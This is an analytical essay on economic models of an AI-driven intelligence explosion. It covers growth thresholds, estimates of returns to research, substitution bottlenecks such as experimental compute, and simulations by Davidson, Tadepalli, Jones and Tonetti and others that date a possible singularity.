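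The sum is exactly 1, which is on the line, if AI does all the software research and nothing else, or all the production of goods and nothing else. The feedback alone then gives steady exponential growth, and anything that people still improve from outside the feedback loop pushes the growth rate up without limit. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise for ever but stay finite at every date. In their example, AI does all the production while people keep finding new ideas, and the growth rate rises with the stock of ideas. Their Type II explosion is singular growth.

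As in the single-technology case, f is roughly AI's share of a sector's spending, and the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one within each sector. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. How fast is enough depends on how easily one task can substitute for another.

### Growth below the threshold

When the sum is below one, the same arithmetic gives the long-run growth rate. The economy settles on a balanced growth path, driven from outside by growth in the number of human workers and researchers. Each round of feedback adds a smaller boost than the last. If the sum is 0.5, an initial boost of 1% is followed by 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, the total is the initial boost divided by (1 − sum).

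When AI does the same share f of the work in all four sectors, people still do the rest, so the outside push shrinks to 1 − f. Every sector then grows

(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53 × f)

times as fast as it would without AI. At f = 5%, that is 1.5 times. At 10% it is 3.6 times, at 12% about 9 times, and at 13% about 41 times. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year grows by about 3% with f at 5% and about 7% with f at 10%. Growth responds slowly at first and then sharply because the formula divides by the distance to the threshold. Going from a sum of 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that distance by a ninth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it.

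Modest growth so far is therefore weak evidence of how close the threshold is. Halfway to the threshold, with f at about 6.6%, growth is less than twice its old rate. Statistical agencies might struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary boom, especially since an economy takes time to reach its new long-run path.

### How far to trust the coefficients

The software coefficient rests mainly on *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the shared law to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured S by how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and research effort by the number of test runs completed each day on the project's testing platform. They used about 255 measurements of S between 2013 and 2024 and allowed for random jumps, such as the one in 2020, when the project added a neural network. Their estimate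 of r was 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are consistent with an r of 1, but also with 0.7.

The estimate depends on the method as much as on the data. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This simple ratio is reliable only when both series have grown steadily for a long time, which was not true here. Erdil and colleagues also warn that volunteers may run more tests when improvements look likely, which would distort the estimate in a direction they cannot determine.

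Chess software may not resemble AI research. Erdil and colleagues also estimated r in four other fields, with central values of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for logical satisfiability solvers. All four are above the chess figure, but each relies on a single average rate of progress, and the 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

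The next table shows what other values would do to two of the thresholds.

| Change to the formula | All four sectors equally | Software, with the others at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 67% |
| Software 0.825 (chess, fitted) | 14% | 82% |
| Software 2.4 (chess, simple ratio) | 11% | 28% |
| Hardware 3 | 18% | 77% |
| Hardware 8.6 | 9% | 49% |
| General research 0 | 14% | 70% |

The software value hardly matters when automation is equal, but it determines whether growth explodes in the more realistic case, where AI takes over software research well before the rest of the economy. At one standard error below the chess estimate, growth would explode only if AI did practically all of the software research.

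Hardware supplies 5 of the 7.53 points in the formula, so the equal-automation threshold depends mostly on Moore's law. The 5 is only as reliable as Jones's measure of the research effort behind Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of a young field can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base, and they cite critics who find the Moore's law results especially sensitive to this choice. If effort had risen 100-fold instead of 18-fold, the coefficient would be 3, and if it had risen only fivefold, it would be 8.6. The history of the chip industry provides another rough check. Chip designers have long relied on computers, and if computers had been doing more than a fifth of the research by value, the formula implies that progress would have accelerated. Density in fact doubled at a steady pace, so either the computers' share was smaller or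 the 5 is too high.

The value for general research has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the American data behind it, from 1948 to 2014, and could not rule out that research effort had no influence on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise almost together, so the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. If effort does matter, they estimate r at about 0.25, a little below the 0.32 that the calibration seems to use.

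The general term may also double count some gains, because American productivity grew partly through better computers and software, which the formula already counts under hardware and software. This matters very little, since removing the term altogether raises the equal-automation threshold from 13% to 14% and the software threshold from 67% to 70%.

The coefficient of 1 on output is an assumption about spending. Seth Benzell, The Unjournal's other reviewer of the 2019 chapter, objected to the chapter's similar assumption that people always save a constant fraction of income. In his models, automation moves income from young workers, who save, to older people, who spend, so investment can fall. If chip purchases rose by only 0.8% for each 1% rise in output, the equal-automation threshold would barely change, but the threshold for automating software research and output together would rise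 from 50% to 56%.

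## Conditions when tasks or inputs cannot replace one another

The conditions so far assume unit substitution, so a lab with enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of computers to test their ideas on. If some inputs or tasks cannot replace others so easily, some explosions that the earlier formulas allow become impossible.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a restaurant hires cooks and rents ovens, and wages rise by 10% relative to the rent on an oven. If the restaurant then uses about 5% more ovens per cook, σ is 0.5. Ovens are a poor substitute for cooks in this case, so the restaurant spends a larger share of its budget on cooks. If it uses about 20% more ovens per cook, σ is 2, and the share it spends on cooks falls.

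Suppose the restaurant spends half its budget on cooks and half on ovens, and cooks become plentiful while the number of ovens stays the same. The table shows how many times as many meals it can make.

| σ | 100 times as many cooks | Unlimited cooks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, increasing a single input can raise output only up to a ceiling. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the formula: if an input takes a share s of spending, an unlimited supply of it multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). This ceiling is low at σ = 0.5 but very high at σ = 0.9. Output therefore looks much the same for a long time whether σ is slightly below one or exactly one, but it is eventually capped only in the first case.

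In AI research, better software multiplies the AI labour, like the cooks, and whatever AI can't supply takes the place of the ovens. Suppose this is a fixed set of tasks that only people can do, and the number of people is constant. If σ is below one, research effort can't rise above some ceiling R_max, and the shared law gives

growth rate of S ≤ k × R_max^λ × S^(−β)

For any positive β, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as S rises. This happens for every value of r = λ/β, because r measures what extra effort yields and here effort has stopped growing.

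A high r only postpones the slowdown. With σ = 0.5, λ = 1 and an equal budget split at the start, AI's share of the research budget is f = 1/(1 + S), where S is the software level relative to its starting value. This share falls from a half towards zero as AI labour gets cheaper. Growth accelerates while f × r exceeds 1, that is, while S < r − 1. The acceleration ends once software has doubled if r = 3, and once it has improved ninefold if r = 10.

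### Experiments and the chips they need

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that people raise most often against a software intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can replace human researchers completely. The lab has one fixed stock of chips for running the AI researchers and another for running their experiments, so better software adds researchers but no experiment chips. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ between research labour and experimental compute:

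- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, the same as r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it is (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the share of research spending that goes on experimental compute.
- If σ is below 1, it is β < 0.

All three are versions of f × r > 1, where f is now labour's share of research spending. As AI labour becomes abundant, f rises towards 1 if σ is above one, stays at 1 − γ if σ equals one, and falls towards zero if σ is below one. In the last case, only a negative β can keep growth accelerating. A negative β means that each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find, so a constant team of human researchers would set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their view a σ below one nearly rules out an explosion on fixed hardware.

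They estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the method from the restaurant example. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, and σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rose for each 1% fall in that relative price. The estimate was 2.58, well above one.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. If small models are a poor guide to large ones, a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current models, so it gets more expensive as those models grow. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

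| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the σ estimates of 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of one. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is also compatible with a σ of one.

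Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second version is more affected by poor data. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That makes one of the two inputs, the number of near-frontier experiments, the same for every company and year. They concede that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Neither version separates research staff from other employees.

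Others have used estimates of σ from other parts of the economy. In a passage that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reproduces, the research group Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Whitfill, in an online exchange about the estimates, cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour's share 41%. With that share and σ = 0.7, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited research labour would raise OpenAI's research effort only about 3.4 times. At σ = 0.89, the increase would be roughly 80 times, enough for a long acceleration before the ceiling mattered.

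A reader's comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objects to extrapolating from today's mix of inputs. If AI companies had their present staff but only one person with an abacus for computing, the same reasoning could have led them to conclude that modern GPUs would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. The comment adds that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by three or four. This is a good reason not to trust any estimate of σ, low or high, over many orders of magnitude. Whitfill accepts that σ may change, and notes that if it fell below one over time, an explosion could start and then die out.

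*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to an argument about automating remote work, argues that an average σ measured today for two broad groups of tasks isn't enough to tell whether a bottleneck exists. In a lab, for example, careful thinking might replace most experiments but not the final full-sized training run. That run would have little effect on an estimate of σ until everything else had become cheap.

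### When the human tasks keep disappearing

Compute for experiments is one bottleneck, and the tasks that only people can do are another. Treating these tasks as a fixed set is a strong assumption, because the progress that makes AI labour cheaper also lets AI do more kinds of work. Davidson and colleagues show that their explosion condition still holds when σ is below one if the non-automated share of tasks, relative to the automated share, shrinks at least (1 − σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

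The rule follows from AI's share of the research budget, f. Write α for the share of tasks that AI does, X for the amount of AI labour and L for human labour. If all tasks matter equally, then

f/(1 − f) = (α/(1 − α))^(1/σ) × (X/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

A rise in X/L lowers f because AI labour becomes cheap, and a rise in α raises f. The two effects cancel when α/(1 − α) grows (1 − σ) times as fast as X/L. If α/(1 − α) grows at least that fast, f never falls, so if f × r > 1 allows an explosion at the start, the explosion is not cut off later.

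The next table starts from a point where AI does half the tasks and shows how many it must do later to keep f from falling.

| Growth in AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| 100-fold | 96% | 86% | 61% |
| 1-million-fold | 99.994% | 99.6% | 80% |

At σ = 0.9, people could keep a fifth of the tasks through a millionfold increase in AI labour. At σ = 0.3, they could keep only six tasks in 100,000. If σ is below one and AI labour grows without limit, the human share has to approach zero, though the condition never requires full automation at any particular date.

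### Tadepalli's two requirements

Davidson and colleagues' rule specifies how fast automation must be, but not whether AI progress would make it that fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes both the required speed and the speed AI progress would produce in one model. He objects that the shared law lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. It implies, for instance, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

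In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that need one another, with σ below one, and the numbers of chips and of human researchers are fixed. One variable, A, stands for the overall level of AI technology, and it follows the shared law with A in place of S. When A rises by 1%, two things happen:

- Efficiency, which is the work that a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, rises by η%. This is what S has meant so far.
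- The share of tasks that only people can perform shrinks by μ%. Tadepalli calls this an improvement in capability.

An explosion occurs if and only if both of these hold:

λ × η > β (efficiency)

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β (capability)

The proof rests on two ceilings. Research effort can't exceed the total number of researchers, human and artificial, and with fixed chips that number eventually grows as A^η. Nor can effort exceed what people would allow if AI labour were free and unlimited. In that case all the human researchers would crowd onto the remaining share of tasks, 1 − α, and effort would be

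L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

When the share of tasks done by humans halves, each remaining human task gets twice the staff, and fewer tasks hold up the rest. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling rises fourfold with each halving, while at σ = 0 it only doubles. Since the human share, 1 − α, shrinks as A^(−μ), the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

In the long run, research effort follows whichever ceiling grows more slowly. Raising effort to the power λ and allowing for the rising difficulty β, the growth rate of A eventually changes in proportion to

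A^(λ × m − β), where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ).

Growth accelerates permanently only if the exponent is positive, which requires both inequalities to hold. When they do, A also reaches infinity in finite time, so every lasting acceleration in this model is singular growth.

A surplus on one side can't make up for a shortage on the other. For example, let λ = β = 1 and σ = 0.5, so that η must exceed 1 and μ must exceed 0.5. If η = 2 and μ = 0.25, AI labour grows quickly, but effort eventually rises only as A^0.5 because the human tasks disappear too slowly, and the growth rate falls. Raising η to 20 would not change that exponent. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which the slowest-improving tasks come to dominate total cost.

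When η = 0.8 and μ = 5, AI soon becomes able to do almost everything, but the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Effort rises only as A^0.8, and progress slows again. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to growth in the population of AI researchers. Without these gains, that population stays the same size.

His capability condition is easier to meet than the rule from Davidson and colleagues. In his notation, their rule requires μ to be at least (1 − σ) × η in the long run, while his requires only that μ exceed (1 − σ) × β/λ. The efficiency condition already makes η larger than β/λ. With η = 2 in the example, their rule requires a μ of 1, but 0.75 is enough for an explosion. In that case, AI's share of the research budget falls towards zero, but growth still accelerates because the tasks that need people disappear quickly enough.

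This also qualifies the earlier result about tasks that AI never takes over. In Tadepalli's model, some human tasks remain at every date, but AI eventually learns every task, which is enough to remove the ceiling. A single task that AI could never do, however small its weight, would restore the ceiling.

Some of Tadepalli's assumptions could fail. He keeps the exponents η and μ constant at every level of technology, although the last tasks may be much harder to automate than earlier ones. He treats an AI that surpasses the best people at a task, such as choosing research directions, only as more efficient at it. Chips in his model only run AI researchers, so the model leaves out the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu study. He calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and leaves it for later work.

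If research can't proceed without experiments and σ between experiments and labour is below one, experiments impose a third ceiling. Suppose a 1% rise in A lets the same chips run e% more informative experiments. The third requirement is λ × e > β. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, e is zero because better algorithms make frontier models larger in the same proportion as they increase the effective compute of research chips, so the condition fails for every positive β. It could hold if AI researchers got steadily better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, which would let each experiment shrink relative to the frontier.

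### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often rely on the same mechanism, applied to all of production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. When most tasks speed up, the remaining tasks limit output.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. With that value, their ceiling formula implies that making software, about 2% of American GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for half of all paid labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by 19%. With σ = 0.75, the same change to labour would more than triple output, so the small gains come largely from the choice of σ.

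These calculations hold the set of automated tasks constant. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines improved much faster than people throughout this period, but their improvement raised productivity mainly because they kept taking over new tasks.

Their simulation lets automation continue. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds research into more ideas. They ran it with two settings, one based on the history of private business and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the first, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. In the second, growth starts at 4.2%, reaches nearly 10%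 by 2040, and makes income infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. In the private-business setting, whether the last 3% of tasks ever become automatable determines whether growth eventually explodes or falls back, but the paths look the same for the first 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti also derive an explosion condition, which answers the long-run question without the simulation. It covers the middle case, in which the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ > 1, where

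Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines get more productive when the stock of ideas rises by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income. With the private-business values λ/β = 1/3, θ_L = 0.5, θ_K = 4.13 and s = 0.36, Φ is 0.95 and growth settles at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. For the computer industry, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

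The first result is close to the threshold. Φ reaches 1 if capital's long-run share is about 38% instead of 36%, and in Jones and Tonetti's own data the share was 42% in 2023. One value in their parameter table would give a share of 41% and a Φ of 1.13, but the value listed for the neighbouring parameter gives exactly 36% and 0.95, so the table probably has the two in the wrong order. An earlier draft, from January 2026, put the baseline above the threshold and reported income 19% above trend by 2060, compared with 13% in the March version. The prediction about whether growth eventually explodes therefore changed between drafts, while the forecast for the next few decades changed only a little.

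For the computer-industry setting, the condition correctly predicts an explosion but puts it too early. Putting c = Φ − 1 = 1.06 and the starting growth rate of 4.2% into the formula for one self-improving technology gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22 years. In the simulation, the explosion takes almost 40 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, which hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all the tasks. Φ describes growth after that point.

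Critics have focused on what the model leaves out. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. He adds that the model does not separate AI ideas from other ideas, so it has no distinct loop in which AI improves AI, and that AI may change λ and β. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour that firms can accumulate. Machines in the model can already replace people within a task, so this would matter most if digital workers could do the last remaining tasks, and in that case growth explodes anyway. Coey offers no alternative simulation and admits that "it takes a model to beat a model".

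Bayesian Investor (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026) expects at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. The disagreement does depend mainly on the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks that people do in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or 1.7% a year. They estimated these shares by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. Tadepalli extrapolates from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and estimates that software progress alone reduces the human share of AI research tasks by about 70% a year. If he is roughly right, a σ of 0.3 would not stop the software loop, though the rest of the economy could still lag far behind. But his method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than some length, and a few short tasks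 that AI still fails at would be weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

### Choosing among the conditions

These bottlenecks don't make simulation necessary for the long-run question. Each bottleneck that other inputs can't get around puts a ceiling on research effort. If the ceiling rises as a power of the technology level, the exponent enters one more inequality. When there are several ceilings, the slowest-rising one determines the long-run outcome. However, the inequalities give different answers, and the choice between them depends on facts about research that nobody has measured well.

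| What limits research on fixed hardware | Condition for an explosion | What one would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that AI labour cannot replace (σ above 1) | λ > β | Returns to research |
| An input with a constant share of the budget (σ = 1) | f × λ > β | AI's share of research spending |
| A fixed set of human tasks, or fixed experiments (σ below 1) | β < 0 | Whether any task or input is truly irreplaceable |
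| Human tasks that keep disappearing (σ below 1) | λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β | Speed of efficiency gains and of automation |
| The same, with experiments also essential | additionally λe > β | How fast informative experiments get cheaper |

Simulating all five rows would give five different futures, so the result would depend on the choice of row as much as the inequality does. More computing can't show which row is right, but experiments inside AI companies could. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomised compute budgets, among other tests. Giving research teams different amounts of compute would show how much progress suffers when experiments are scarce. If the teams also had different amounts of AI labour, the results would show how far extra AI labour makes up for missing compute, which is what σ measures. But the trial would cover only the range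 of labour and compute that a company can afford to vary, and an explosion would soon go beyond that range.

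## Dates and speeds that a condition leaves open

Each of these conditions determines only whether growth explodes. Calculating the date takes more information, even in the simplest case of one technology on fixed hardware. Suppose two labs both have r = 1.2, and software in both initially grows at g = 5 a year in natural-log units. The first lab has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and the second has λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. The time formula gives 1/(c × g) years until software reaches infinity, where c = λ − β. That is 2 years for the first lab, where c is 0.1, and 4 years for the second, where c is 0.05.

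r is the ratio of the two exponents, while the date depends on the difference between them. In the second lab, extra research effort helps half as much and progress gets harder half as fast. These changes cancel in the ratio, but each improvement now raises the growth rate by only half as much, so the acceleration takes twice as long to build up. The labs stay close together at first. They reach a thousandfold gain after 1.0 and 1.2 years, and a millionfold gain after 1.5 and 2.0.

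### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

Modellers usually can't distinguish these two labs using the historical data from which they estimate r. Suppose research effort has grown steadily by 50% a year and software by 63%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a year's extra effort speeds progress up by 27.5%, and a year's extra difficulty slows it down by the same factor, so software keeps growing by 63% a year. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the speedup is 12.9%, the extra difficulty again cancels it, and software still grows by 63%. Both pairs fit every data point, as does any other pair with λ/β = 1.2.

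Only a departure from steady growth can distinguish the two values of λ. If a lab doubled its research effort overnight, progress would speed up by 52% with λ = 0.6 but by 23% with λ = 0.3. Automating the research would also increase effort suddenly, but too late to inform a forecast made beforehand.

The same r can give very different dates depending on λ. Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The first doubling of S takes 4.5 months. The central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give r = 1.39 and c = 0.39, which makes each doubling 0.76 times as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast. But a λ this high is unusual. With the same r and first doubling time, the tenfold speed-up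 takes about three years if λ = 0.6 and about six if λ = 0.3.

### How much the date would vary by chance

Li and colleagues also worked out how uncertain the date would be if every parameter were known. In their version of the law, S rises in jumps as improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplying S by some factor. Improvements arrive more often as S rises. Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the size of the jumps, growth is certain to explode if r is above 1 and certain not to if r is 1 or less, so randomness changes the date but not the condition.

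The date has an exact probability distribution that can be found without simulation. With the central values above and jumps that each double S, the infinity arrives after 19 months on average, with a 5% chance of arriving before 9.7 months and a 5% chance of arriving after 32 months. Smaller and more frequent jumps would narrow this range. The standard deviation stays at 37% of the expected time remaining, however much time has passed, so watching the process doesn't narrow the range in relative terms.

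Uncertainty about r spreads the dates much further. Li and colleagues took a distribution in which r has a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09, held β at 1.01, and looked only at the cases with r above 1. The median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits are longer than five years and 7% are longer than ten. The expected wait is infinite because the waits are so long when r is barely above 1. In a Monte Carlo simulation with this distribution, the mean explosion date would keep getting later as the number of runs increased, while the median would settle.

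These figures also depend on the β of 1.01. For a given r, the time to infinity is 1/(β × (r − 1) × g), so a β of 0.25 would make every wait about four times as long and raise the median to nearly six years.

### Transients

With one technology, the level of S determines everything that happens next, so the formula holds from the start. With several technologies, growth also depends on their levels relative to one another. A model usually starts with these levels out of proportion and takes time to settle into its long-run pattern. The long-run conditions leave out this early behaviour, called a transient, which can take up much of the time before an explosion.

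The earlier example of software and chips that help each other shows the size of the effect. The spillovers were 0.5 in both directions, and the diminishing returns were 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, which puts the pair just above the threshold. If chips start out improving at 30% a year and software at 14%, both continuously compounded, their growth rates are already in their long-run ratio, and the exact solution reaches infinity in 100 years. If software starts at 100% a year instead, it reaches infinity in 53 years.

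The condition is the same in both cases. In the second case, software improves quickly at first, then slows as improvements get harder to find. At any given level of chips, software still ends up about 3.7 times as good as in the first case, so chips improve nearly twice as fast from then on.

### The automation-shock simulation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind on their four-sector economy. The economy starts on a growth path calibrated to recent trends in AI. Those trends are steep, with the stock of AI computing power doubling every seven months according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column on the paper. AI then takes over a given share of the tasks in each sector, and the program steps the economy forward in time. Because the simulation can't reach infinite growth, it counts growth above 200% a year as a singularity.

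The table sets the simulated dates beside the sum from the calibrated explosion formula, which has to exceed 1.

| Share of tasks that AI takes over | Sum | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| Everything | 7.53 | about 1 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the first two dates. The table follows the paper's figure, in which more automation brings the singularity closer.)

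The sum doesn't put the dates in the right order. Automating all software research gives a lower sum than automating a fifth of everything, but it brings the singularity three years earlier. The sum measures how much each round of feedback adds, but not how long the round takes. When automation is uniform, hardware contributes most to the sum because the difficulty of improving chips rises slowly. For the same reason, chip research takes a long time to deliver its gains. In the two-technology example, a boost to chip research takes about 12 years to produce half of its eventual effect if chips improve at 30% a year, while a boost to software research takes about eight months if software improves at 100% a year.

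The first two rows also depart from the formula for a single technology, in which the date is inversely proportional to the margin above the threshold. The margin in the second row is four times as large as in the first, but the date is less than twice as close. This is probably because much of the early growth comes from how fast each sector was already growing when automation arrived.

Growth of 200% a year, the rate used in the 200% test, means tripling each year, or about 1.1 in natural-log units. By the formula for one technology, the mathematical singularity comes another 11 months after growth reaches that rate if c is 1, but nine years after if c is 0.1. The weaker the explosion, the longer the gap between very fast growth and the singularity. Davidson and colleagues point out in their column that output may take many decades to diverge when the economy is only just above the threshold.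 They also call the six-year case illustrative, because it leaves out the bottlenecks that arise when tasks can't easily replace one another.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the exercise from a different starting growth path. The explosion condition stays the same because it contains no growth rate, but the dates change. The forecast therefore depends on the starting path, which deserves as much scrutiny as the returns to research.

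### A latest date by formula

Davidson and colleagues' proof of their eigenvalue condition still gives an upper bound on the time an explosion takes, without running the model. The proof compares the economy with a simpler process that is never faster and that reaches infinity at a known date.

For software and chips, the comparison starts from the mix of gains that the eigenvalue describes, with one step defined as a 1% gain in software and a 2.24% gain in chips. If one technology has completed fewer steps than the other, it gets at least as much help as it would if the two were level, so it grows at least as fast. When they are level, each further step raises the growth rate of software by about 0.12% (0.5 × 2.24 − 1) and the growth rate of chips by about 0.053% (0.5 − 0.2 × 2.24).

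Whichever technology is behind therefore does no worse than a single technology with c = 0.053. The starting growth rate in that comparison is the slower of the two, measured in steps. Chips start at 0.3/2.24, or 0.134, which is slower than software in both of the cases above. Then

years to infinity ≤ 1/(0.053 × 0.134), or about 141.

The bound is the same for both starting paths, although the true dates are 100 and 53 years, because it doesn't account for the head start that fast software gives to chips. A better mix, with 2.14% for chips instead of 2.24%, lowers the bound to exactly 100 years for the first path. But an upper bound can't rule out a much earlier date, which matters more to anyone who has to prepare. The simulation adds the date itself and the growth rates along the way. With two technologies, an exact solution also gives these, but with four sectors the practical method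 is to step the equations forward.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation of software alone

Davidson and Houlden ask how much AI progress a software intelligence explosion would produce in a short time. Their simulation begins when a company deploys ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). They define ASARA as AI that can replace each of the company's researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The simulation holds computing hardware constant from then on.

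They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They assume that software has supplied half of that progress and growing compute the other half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. For scale, they note that GPT-2 came three years before the model behind the first ChatGPT, which came three years before o3.

The computer draws four inputs at random for each run. The first three come from log-uniform distributions, in which every doubling within the range is equally likely, and the fourth comes from a uniform distribution.

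| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes largely from surveys. When Davidson and Houlden asked AI researchers how much abundant AI labour would speed up software progress, the answers implied 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on how they phrased the question. A simple calculation gave 15. It assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 5.5, the square root of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only a further 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems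 would already have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

The next two inputs, r and p, replace λ and β. Research effort in the model combines AI labour and a fixed amount of experimental compute, with σ = 1 and equal weights at the median. The model's r therefore corresponds to f × r in earlier sections, and its p is f × λ. Together, r and p determine how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, through c = p × (1 − 1/r). The median values give c = 0.05, the same as in the second lab above.

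Davidson and Houlden sample r and p independently, and they defend this with the point about steady growth. The data are evidence about the ratio r, so if they indicate that r is 2, a higher p should imply a higher β. That is reasonable for r and p, but p and the initial speed-up should be positively correlated. If extra labour strongly raises the pace of research, a vast AI workforce should too. Among the runs that accelerate, sampling p and the initial speed-up independently probably makes both very early and very late explosions look rarer than they should.

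Even if r is exactly 1.2, the time formula puts the infinity anywhere from six weeks to seven years after deployment, depending on where the initial speed-up and p fall in their ranges. This ignores the limits of software.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations, and they assume that training ASARA takes 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a gain of about 10,000-fold. They widen this to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold.

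They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people. For example, the brain sees very little data for its number of connections, experts spend only part of their time learning anything relevant, and human teaching material is far from ideal. These add up to 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though they cut the top of that range to 10 in case some items count the same gain twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year. They admit that much of this is guesswork and note, as a reason for scepticism, that the largest documented gain in training efficiency is about a hundredfold over three years.

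### Results, variants and warnings

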